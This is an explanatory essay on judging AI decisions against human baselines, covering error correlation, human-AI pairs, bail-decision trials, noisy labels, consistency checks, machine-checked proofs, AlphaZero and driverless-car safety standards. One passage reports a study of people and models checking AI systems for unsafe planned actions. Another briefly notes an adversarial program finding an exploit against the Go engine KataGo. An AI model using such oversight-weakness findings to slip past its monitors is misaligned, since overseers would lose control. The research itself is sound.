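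Human judgments of difficulty can sometimes help predict when a model will be right. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments and to rate how difficult and feasible each prediction was. The models' ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy, but the models were more often right on the questions that human experts rated as easier. The experts were judging how predictable an experiment was, which may be more useful than knowing how many people get a school problem wrong.

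A model's internal activity is another possible guide. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that simple statistical tools can use this activity to estimate, before the model answers, how likely it is to succeed. The questions rated hard by this measure differ systematically from those that people consider hard. A company that runs its own model could use such estimates to decide which questions to send elsewhere, but they would be unavailable to a doctor who sees only the model's answers.

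### The ceiling on a joint decision

Machines that fail where people fail are easier to predict, but they make worse partners. Complementarity is the case in which a person and a machine together decide better than either does alone. At best, the pair is right whenever at least one of them is:

ceiling = 1 − chance that both are wrong

Suppose a doctor makes the right admission decision for 80% of patients and a model does so for 90%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong for 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of patients, so choosing between their decisions can give at most 98% accuracy. If the doctor is also wrong for every patient the model gets wrong, both are wrong for 10%, and the maximum is 90%. The model reaches that alone, so the doctor's decisions can't improve accuracy.

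To reach 98%, someone has to know whom to trust each time the two disagree. With independent errors, the doctor and the model are both right about 72 patients in every 100 and both wrong about 2. The model alone is right about 18, and the doctor alone about 8. If the doctor makes the final decision and picks the right side in a share *s* of those 26 disagreements, then:

accuracy of the pair = 72% + 26% × *s*

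Settling the disagreements by coin toss would give 85%, which is worse than always following the model. To do better than the model, the doctor has to pick the right side in more than 18 of the 26 disagreements (69%).

This is harder if the doctor doesn't know how good the model is, a problem that Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analyse mathematically. Someone who knew exactly how a model's predictions related to the truth could benefit from any new information in them. Someone who doesn't know can be sure of a benefit only under a stricter condition:

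γ < δ × *v*

Here γ is the most that the person's and the machine's errors might vary together, and δ is the least that the machine's predictions might vary with the truth. The last term, *v*, is the share of the variation in the person's predictions that is noise. If the errors are unrelated or tend in opposite directions, any useful machine meets the condition. The more the errors vary together, the better the machine or the worse the person has to be to meet it.

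Byun and Wilder compared GPT-5's forecasts with people's. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench questions and 0.22 on the results of 43 survey experiments. Some of the correlation on ForecastBench is unavoidable, since even good forecasters share some errors. When the researchers told GPT-5 to argue against the obvious answer, its forecasts of the survey experiments became less accurate, but the correlation fell to −0.34. Combining these forecasts with people's reduced the error by about 6%, compared with 3% for GPT-5's ordinary forecasts, because their errors were less like people's. However, the gain was small, and only this one of the 12 prompt changes tried made the correlation negative.

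People also tend to overlook how much of their information they share with the AI. A doctor and a model may both have read the same misleading scan, and the doctor may then take the model's agreement as independent confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyzes how this mistake affects their joint performance. When the person and the AI share a moderate amount of knowledge, they do better together than either does alone only if the AI is neither too weak nor too strong. If the AI is weak, the harm from misusing its advice outweighs the benefit of the information it adds, and if it is very strong, it does better without the person.

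### What pairs have achieved

In most experiments, a person and an AI working together do worse than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large gain, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations. The table shows how the second comparison varied.

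| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two alone (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 (could be chance) |

One team tested the same kind of AI advice on different tasks. At identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. If their errors were independent, a pair that always chose the right answer when either had it would have scored about 95% on the birds and 88% on the reviews.

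Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but a simpler explanation is that people started too far behind the AI on the reviews to catch up. In over 95% of the systems they examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. The advice raised people's scores by 9 points on the birds and by 14 on the reviews, so it helped more on the task where the pair did worse than the AI alone.

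Neither explaining the AI's advice nor showing its confidence made a significant difference on average, although researchers had put a lot of work into both. Creative work may go better because a person can supply the idea and the AI can fill in routine detail. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, which is too few to show whether this helps.

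Those experiments ended in mid-2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse studies of generative AI, and they plan to keep updating the results. By October 2026 the agents had included 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. As in that review, human-AI pairs did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35.

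This time, experiments that divided the work between the person and the machine had better results on both comparisons, but the researchers caution that those experiments may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. The second comparison rests on just 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the studies never measured how well the AI did alone. Those studies can show that people do better with the AI's help, but not that adding a person improves on the AI alone.

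For tasks on which the AI is already clearly better, the finding makes plausible the *JAMA* article's argument that keeping a doctor involved may make its decisions worse. Most of the experiments didn't involve doctors, though.

Another test shows how users can miss this. According to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, people who took the test with an AI's help scored lower on average than the AI did alone. They sometimes accepted its wrong answers or overruled its right ones. Both strong and weak performers overestimated how well they had done.

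### Why the ceiling is hard to reach

Two experiments measured both the ceiling and how close a pair could get to it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions about general knowledge, long texts and whether someone was being deceptive. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957 questions like those people face when checking AI systems, such as whether a planned action is unsafe. In both, the human answer was the most common one among three people. A third study, *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), calculated a ceiling for 89 judgements about research but didn't test how close a pair could get to it.

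| Questions | People | Model | Ceiling | Result of combining them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, reading and deception | 49.9% | 68.9% | 77.8% | 69.3% |
| Checking AI systems | 62.5% | 65.3% | 78.0% | 0.3 points below the better of the two, on average |
| Judging research | 41.6% | 62.9% | 77.5% | Not tested |

The ceilings are 9 to 15 points above the models' scores, so people knew much that the models didn't. Part of that gap comes from how the questions were chosen. Shi and colleagues, for example, looked for tasks on which a model scored below 70%, since a nearly perfect model would leave people little to add. The gap on ordinary work may be much smaller.

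To choose between the two answers, both teams relied largely on confidence, for example by using the human answer whenever the model was unsure. This method fails if the model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, and Xu and colleagues found little difference between the two. In Shi's experiment, Claude Sonnet stated more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human group. In some, the human-model pair did better than its stronger member alone, but the gains generally fell far short of the ceiling.

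The alternative is to let people see the model's suggestions and decide for themselves. Shi and colleagues showed some participants up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order, with a short reason for each. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong when working alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their errors became more like the model's, which lowers the ceiling on their combined accuracy from 78.0% to about 72.4%.

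People sometimes missed the correct answer even when it was on the list. On two of the question sets, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, only 11% and 16% of those who chose from the list picked the right one. Guessing among three would have given 33%. People also became worse at recognising unsafe plans, with accuracy on detailed ones falling from 89.7% to 81.2%. The design can't establish that the suggestions caused these changes, but results moved in the same direction with a second form of help, from Google's Gemini. That help raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, so it would have looked like a success in a study that reported only the total.

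Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, but only on the questions where the model was least confident. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Almost all of the gain came from accepting correct suggestions. On questions the model got wrong, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues also divided each question into parts and gave people the parts that the model was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 18 on very hard academic questions, but it didn't improve accuracy at spotting deception. They think the model split those conversations by subject, although the task was to judge whether somebody was lying. Dividing the work seems to help only if it separates the parts people are good at from the parts the model is good at.

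Despite these failures, a person may still be a better partner for a model than another model. In Shi's experiment, people's errors correlated with a model's at 0.41, while Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60. A person paired with a model had a ceiling of 78% to 79%, compared with 75% for the two models. The participants were paid online workers, and specialists who know when the model tends to fail might get closer to that ceiling.

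### Weaknesses of difference-based evaluation

A list of differences isn't enough to rank the systems. Suppose that for every 1,000 patients, one model causes 30 unnecessary admissions and misses 1 serious infection, while another causes 5 and misses 3. If a missed infection is as bad as 10 unnecessary admissions, the first model's errors total 40 and the second's total 35, so the second is better. If it is as bad as 20, the totals are 50 and 65, so the first is better. The hospital has to decide how bad each error is, and then it is again choosing between the models by comparing their scores.

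Comparing a model's errors with people's also requires a human reference, which has most of the problems of an ordinary baseline. A model that disagrees with junior doctors may agree with specialists. In the HumanVQA experiment, the similarity between a model's errors and people's depended on the viewing conditions. Comparing errors case by case also takes more data, and few hospitals could ask several doctors to judge the 1,000 cases that Klein and colleagues recommend.

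Many differences are harmless, and some are improvements. The stronger models in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* were right where people are often wrong, so counting every difference as a fault would have penalized them for correct answers. If a model gives more weight to blood tests than doctors do, that alone is no reason for a hospital to change anything. The difference matters if the model fails on patients whose blood tests are misleading, or if doctors who don't know about the difference trust the model with those patients. It could also be a reason to use the model, if doctors tend to overlook what the blood tests show.

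## How can a decision be judged without a reliable answer key?

A model that gives more weight to blood tests than doctors do may be making a mistake or correcting theirs. The hospital can tell only if it knows which patients needed a bed, and often it doesn't. An earlier decision may have prevented the outcome that would have shown whether a patient needed one, or the recorded answers may come from people who make mistakes themselves. On the hardest questions, there may be nobody who can check the model's answer.

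### Outcomes that an earlier decision hides

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends largely on what the judge predicts the defendant would do if released. The court can check this prediction only if the judge releases him, by seeing whether he comes back for trial and whether the police arrest him again.

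The outcomes in court records are selective labels, meaning they are known only for cases in which an earlier human decision allowed them to be seen. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Selective Labels Problem* that released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants, which makes it hard to test a program on them. Suppose a program would release a man whom the judge jailed. A researcher could look at released defendants with similar files, but the judge may have jailed him because of something not in his file, such as a threat he made in the courtroom. The released defendants would then be safer than he was, and the program would look better than it is.

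One way around this is to compare lenient judges with strict ones. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose later behaviour they know, and have the program jail the 10 it rates as riskiest. They then compare the crimes committed by the remaining 80 with those committed by the strict judge's 80. Everyone in both groups was released, so the researchers don't have to guess what a jailed person would have done. If the program's 80 commit fewer crimes, it chose whom to jail better than the strict judge did.

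This comparison can't test a program that would release someone whom even the lenient judge jailed. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), who study racial disparities in such predictions, address this by estimating what would happen under a judge who released everyone. Suppose 14% of released defendants commit a crime under judges who release 70% of them, 16% under judges who release 80%, and 18% under judges who release 90%. Extending the trend gives an estimate of about 20% for all defendants, including those who were jailed, but only if the trend continues past the most lenient real judge.

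In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, a program could reduce crime by up to about 25% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to about 42% fewer people without increasing crime. Either would require releasing some people whom the judges had jailed, so these figures depend partly on estimates of what those people would have done.

The researchers also warn that judges may have aims the program's score leaves out. A judge may care more about violent crime than about other crime, or may want to avoid worsening racial inequality. They checked both and found that the simulated gains covered every category of crime, including violent crime, and were possible while reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. They couldn't check aims nobody recorded, such as letting a single father keep his job.

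They then had an algorithm predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and concluded that a key problem was judges treating irrelevant details as informative. Goldberg's clinicians had a similar weakness, which would help explain how a program could do better with less information than the judge had.

### A trial with real judges

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses an experiment instead of differences between judges. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge can release a defendant on a signed promise to return or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history, estimates whether a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns these estimates into a recommendation, which the researchers showed to the judge in a randomly chosen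 half of the cases.

The study's design allows a comparison of the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. The study counts two kinds of error: releasing someone who then commits a crime, and requiring bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Needless bail can't be observed directly, because nobody knows how the people required to post bail would have behaved if the judge had released them without it.

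Random assignment makes it possible to measure a change in needless bail without knowing how common it is. About the same share of defendants in each half would stay out of trouble if released, and each of them either goes free or faces needless bail. Therefore:

change in needless bail = −(change in correct releases)

If a judge correctly releases 60 people per 100 cases without the score and 57 with it, needless bail must have risen by 3 per 100. The researchers can calculate this change because they can count correct releases.

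The table covers 1,891 first arrests and shows how often the judge and the score agreed.

| Judge's decision | Score's recommendation | Judge had not seen the score | Judge had seen the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Release | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the score reduced disagreement from about 30% of cases to about 25%, so it influenced some decisions. But it made no significant difference to either kind of error.

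The score never made decisions alone, so the researchers had to estimate how it would have performed. Replacing the judge with the score changes nothing in cases where the two agree. Where the judge released someone and the score recommended bail, the researchers could see whether the release went wrong. They couldn't see what would have happened where the judge required bail and the score recommended release, which was 9.4% of the cases in which the judge hadn't seen the score. They calculated the results under the best and worst assumptions about these people, then narrowed the range using the other half of the trial, in which the judge had seen the score.

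Even with this uncertainty, the score alone would have required needless bail substantially more often than the judge did, while the rate of new crimes among released people generally did not differ significantly between the two. Meta's Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge when given the same information as the score. The 2024 version by Ben-Michael and colleagues also covers missed court dates and violent crime, and reports that the score alone made significantly more errors overall than the judge on both.

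These results seem to contradict the simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, but those simulations compared a program with judges who jailed the same number of people. In Wisconsin, the score recommended bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. A cutoff this strict will produce more needless bail even if the score ranks defendants well. A fairer test of the ranking would relax the cutoff until the score recommended bail as often as the judge required it. The trial is still the better guide for a county that plans to use the recommendations as they are.

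Ben-Michael and colleagues also examined how the choice between judge and score depends on how bad each error is. The judge alone was clearly better when needless bail was counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio the data were inconclusive. The score was not clearly better at any ratio they tried, from 1:100 to 100:1.

The researchers analysed only about 40% of the trial's cases, all from one county, and describe the results as an illustration of their method. Their definition of a correct decision is also incomplete. If someone would commit a crime whether or not he had to pay bail, requiring bail counts as correct even though it does not prevent the crime.

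Hospitals face the same problem of hidden outcomes. Nobody knows whether a patient who recovered on the ward would have been fine at home. A hospital could copy the Wisconsin design by showing doctors a model's admission advice for a random half of patients. It could then count how many patients sent home stayed well and how many came back seriously ill.

### When the people who wrote the answer key make mistakes

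Sometimes every case has an answer, but the person who gave it is not always right. Suppose two doctors answer a yes-or-no question about each patient. Each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They agree 82% of the time, because both are right for 81% of patients and both wrong for 1%. A perfect machine agrees with a doctor only when that doctor is right, which is 90% of the time.

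If the first doctor's answers become the answer key, the second doctor scores 82% and the perfect machine scores 90%. The machine appears to be wrong about a tenth of the patients, but the first doctor made all of those errors. A machine could score 95% only by repeating some of that doctor's mistakes. Ng gave a similar warning about labels that reflect one person's judgement.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) presents a way to compare people and machines when all the labels come from fallible people. The method calculates the highest average accuracy the people could have and the lowest accuracy the machine could have. If the machine's minimum is above the people's maximum, the machine is more accurate than the average person who supplied the labels.

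The people's maximum comes from how often they agree:

people's average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between them)

Two people who are both right always agree. If each is right with probability *p*, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, then they are both right, and so agree, at least *p*² of the time. This means *p* can't be more than the square root of their agreement rate. For the two doctors, that limit is √0.82, or about 90.6%, which is only slightly above their true accuracy of 90%.

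That shortcut can fail when people differ greatly in skill. If one doctor is always right and another guesses, they agree half the time, and the shortcut gives a maximum of 71% even though their average accuracy is 75%. The guaranteed version also includes each person's agreement with themselves, which is always 100%. This raises the maximum for the two equally good doctors to 95.4%, but the effect shrinks as more people supply labels.

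The machine's minimum is simply how often it agrees with the people's combined answer, usually a majority vote:

machine's accuracy ≥ its agreement with the majority

This assumes that when the majority is wrong, the machine is more likely to be right than to give the same wrong answer. With only one doctor's answers for comparison, even a perfect machine can only be shown to be at least 90% accurate, which is too low to prove that it is better than the doctors. With three equally good doctors, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, so a perfect machine can be shown to be at least 97.2% accurate. The doctors can then be shown to be at most 93.8% accurate, which proves that the machine is better.

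The assumption about the machine is the riskier one, because many models learn from human labels. Suppose five people label a set of yes-or-no questions. All five answer 70% of the questions correctly. On each of the others, a common misconception misleads three of them, though not always the same three. The people are then right 82% of the time on average, while their majority answer is right only 70% of the time. A model that has learned to copy the majority is also right 70% of the time, but because it always agrees with the majority, the method would put its accuracy at a minimum of 100%, compared with a maximum of about 93% for the people. The model would be rated superhuman even though it is right less often than the average person.

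Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions on tasks with known answers. Ten online workers named the most common colour in 100 pictures, each containing 20 to 40 objects, and the most common shape in another 100. The workers averaged 84% accuracy for colours and 54% for shapes, and both assumptions held.

The researchers then applied the method to language tests whose true answers nobody knows for certain. In one test, the task is to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SemBERT, a program from 2020, agreed with the combined answers of five people on 91.9% of 10,000 questions. The guaranteed maximum for the people was 90.4%, or 87.9% using the shortcut. The paper reports 99.99% confidence that SemBERT was better than the average person, based on the shortcut. With the guaranteed maximum, the same formula gives roughly 70%. SemBERT had also trained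 on labels made in the same way as those in the test, so it could have learned some of the labellers' mistakes.

Xu and colleagues recommend obtaining a small set of reliable answers, where possible, to check the assumptions. For a model that reads X-rays, a hospital could use the results of later biopsies, but doctors choose whom to biopsy, so the problem of selective labels returns.

### Checking answers against one another

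Even when nobody knows the right answer, we can sometimes show that two answers can't both be right. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.6 and gives 0.5 to the event not happening. The two should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1. A forecaster who believed these numbers would pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and $0.50 for one worth $1 if it doesn't. The tickets cost $1.10 together and exactly one of them pays $1, so the forecaster loses $0.10 whatever happens.

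Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested machines for contradictions like this in chess, forecasting and legal judgements. Chess engines are too strong for people to check their evaluations directly, but anyone can see that two equivalent positions should have the same value. The researchers found an engine that gave such positions opposite evaluations. GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would get worse over time, although a record can only stay the same or improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his criminal record.

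In each case, at least one of the machine's answers must be wrong, though the test doesn't show which. The tester only needs to know how the answers should relate to each other, which can be much easier than knowing the correct answers.

Passing a consistency test is much weaker evidence than failing one. A forecaster who gives 0.1 to an event and 0.9 to its opposite is consistent. But if the event happens, that forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.81, far worse than the roughly 0.21 of an inconsistent forecaster who said 0.6 and 0.5 (lower scores are better). Someone who answers 0.5 to every yes-or-no question also passes this test without knowing anything.

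Consistency may be a useful early sign of accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured how much a trader could earn from the contradictions in a model's forecasts. Models with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. These checks take minutes, so they can be run long before a forecast about 2028 can be scored. But if developers trained models to pass the checks, the models could become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

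A simpler test is to ask the same question in several ways and see whether the answer changes. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tried this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, most of them from professional exams. They reworded the questions, reordered the options, added irrelevant details or translated the text, then compared each model's answers. They counted a result as consistent if it scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 means every version got the same answer.

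| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

The paper's main finding is that 60% of the wrong answers were consistent. Most of the errors were consistent because most of the answers were, and about 94% of the consistent answers were right. A company that accepted only consistent answers would reduce its error rate by about a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%, but 1,213 of the original 2,014 errors would remain.

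Those remaining errors are hard to remove by asking again, because in 78% of them the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. Requiring perfect consistency hardly helped. Comparing the two models would also miss some errors, because both were consistently wrong on 159 of the same items, about 3.5 times as many as expected if their errors were independent.

A consistent answer is also less trustworthy when the questions are hard for the model, as GPT-4.1's consistent mistakes on difficult science questions showed. In the same study, Ding found that GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate, so a company choosing between them by consistency would have picked the larger model without getting more accurate answers. Ding's results and those of Zhang and colleagues both suggest testing a model on a sample of questions with known answers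 before relying on consistency for the rest.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics allows a much stronger check than consistency. Every step in a formal proof must follow from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a program can check each one. This works even if nobody knows in advance whether the theorem is true, and even if no person could have found the proof.

A recent example is VP ≠ VNP, a statement about two quantities that mathematicians calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row:

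determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

For larger tables, both formulas contain an enormous number of products, but the minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts. Mathematicians had suspected since the late 1970s that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of this on November 23, 2026, both with versions for Lean, a widely used proof checker. The theorem is that, over ordinary numbers, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. In *VP ≠ VNP*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year."

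A human baseline is useless for a theorem that no one has proved, because every human score is zero and no expert has an answer key. A proof checker can still determine whether a machine's proof is correct.

People still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the theorem they care about. If someone defined the permanent wrongly, Lean could accept a flawless proof of a different result. The definitions are usually much easier to check than the whole proof because they are far shorter.

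A proof checker can also test a model's consistency and correctness together. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often write a faulty step in a proof, then recognise the fault when they see that step alone. A consistency test would reveal the contradiction, and the checker also establishes which judgement was right.

This approach works outside mathematics when someone can state exactly what counts as correct. For example, engineers can sometimes prove that a program will never divide by zero. No one can define a correct bail decision that exactly, because whether a release was right depends on what the defendant does next and on how a court weighs his freedom against the risk.

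### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

If a machine is better than people at a task, its differences from them may be worth learning from. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it could have found ideas that generations of players had missed. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find such ideas and teach them to grandmasters.

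The researchers began with positions in which AlphaZero had searched a good line of play and a worse one. They looked for simple patterns in the program's internal activity that were stronger along the good line, and treated each one as a possible concept. It might correspond to a plan, such as giving up a piece now for a better attack later, but they didn't need to name it.

Many of these patterns could have been meaningless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. First, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed each pattern. They kept the pattern if the weaker version then chose the full program's moves more often in new positions of the same kind. Second, they compared AlphaZero's games with human games and kept patterns that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's.

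Four top grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set. They learned from examples of good moves, without anyone explaining the concepts in words.

With only four players and a small number of puzzles, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the concepts, because some of it may have come from getting used to the kind of puzzle. The answer key was AlphaZero's own moves, so the results show that the grandmasters learned to play more like AlphaZero in these positions. That is probably an improvement, because AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, but strong programs can have blind spots. KataGo was already superhuman at Go when a program trained to attack it found a trick, which a Go expert then learned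 and used to beat it.

The study still gives a practical reason to examine differences that an accuracy score would hide. Beating a grandmaster shows that the program is stronger, but positions where it repeatedly makes a move no grandmaster would consider may also show what it knows. Chess suits this approach unusually well because thousands of games had already established that AlphaZero's judgement was better. A hospital has no such record for a model that relies more on blood tests than its doctors do. Before teaching its doctors to rely on them more, it would need a trial showing that patients did better when doctors followed the model.

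## What standard do law and safety rules set for machine decisions?

A hospital can run a trial before it decides how far to trust a model, but a regulator has to set a standard earlier. Before driverless cars are allowed on public roads, somebody must state how safe they have to be, and compared with what. The rule could limit the number of crashes, require sound engineering, or require the car to drive as well as a person. Driving is the best example because governments have counted human crashes for decades.

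### The careful and competent driver

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles and use it to judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles.

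The phrase "competent and careful driver" comes from the law on human drivers, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* points out. A driver who falls below that standard commits the offence of careless driving, and one who falls far below it commits dangerous driving.

The Act lets ministers set the standard at the careful driver's level or higher. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that review British law, had considered using a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or the average driver. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes a standard "equivalent" to the first.

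Nobody has defined the careful and competent driver exactly. The department had earlier asked for evidence and received 80 responses, which it summarises in a second document also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026). A few respondents objected that even the courts have no absolute standard of careless driving. The draft therefore describes behaviour in ten principles, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and driving predictably, all of which an examiner can test. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This at least identifies a group of people who could be tested.

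The department also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but decided that British trials would be too small to show whether a company had met it. For example, American drivers on the streets where Waymo runs its robotaxis have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. A new company would need to drive roughly 14 million miles without such a crash to be 95% confident of beating that rate. A pilot of 50 cars, each driving 30,000 miles a year, would take more than nine years to drive that far.

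Judging behaviour avoids the wait but relies on the department's stated assumption that cars which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. A car could pass every test and still crash in a situation no examiner thought of. The Act's safeguard is a yearly report on how the authorised cars have performed, which would reveal any such failure after people had been hurt.

The statement is not yet final, and vehicles can't be authorised under the Act until both Houses of Parliament approve it. The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects the final version to reach Parliament in 2027. Two days after MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November, Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, still described the statement as a draft and reported a complaint from the motor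 industry's professional body that it set no requirements for the technicians who repair the cars. In Parallel Parliament's *Driverless Vehicles* (2025), a minister gives the second half of 2027 for full implementation of the Act.

Other countries are adopting a similar standard. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In a meeting record reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the working group's co-chair explains that the rules depend more on a "safety case", the manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe, and on monitoring after launch than on strict pass marks.

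### How Waymo compares itself with people

The largest body of evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five American urban areas with nobody at the wheel. The table compares their crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The first three rows are calculated from Waymo's rounded figures.

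| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Any injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Any injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Any injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

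Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. That may be why its advantage is smallest in rear-end collisions, since good driving does little to stop another driver from hitting a car from behind.

The "expected" column is a human baseline, and Waymo had to make several adjustments to get it. It uses police records only from the counties where it operates, and only for passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, leaving out freeways. It then weights each area by how much its own cars drive there:

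benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in area *i* × human crash rate in area *i*)

Suppose people crash four times per million miles downtown and once in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 1.75 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi that does three quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with 3.25, the rate people would have if they drove that mix. If it crashed twice per million miles, it would look less safe than people when compared with 1.75, even though it would be safer than people driving the same mix.

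The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting human crashes instead of crashed vehicles would nearly halve the human rate and wrongly make Waymo look worse by comparison.

Under-reporting, by contrast, makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo has to report every injury crash to the federal government, while people fail to report about 32% of theirs to the police. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for this. The correction is a national estimate that may not hold in each city, but without it Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which probably understates its lead on those measures.

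Waymo chose these methods and has an obvious interest in the result, but it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) matched vehicles, roads and locations in a similar way for the first 56.7 million miles. The benchmark still doesn't account for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. With only three serious crashes, the measured reduction could differ by chance from the true one, which could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%. Deaths are too rare to compare separately.

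### An average driver and a careful one

Waymo's benchmark is the average of all drivers on the road, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. An MP quoted by Westminster Brief objected that this makes the figures hard to relate to the British standard of a careful and competent driver, because the average includes drivers who are neither.

How far apart the two bars are depends on how much of the crashing the bad drivers do:

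careful drivers' crash rate = average rate × (their share of crashes / their share of miles)

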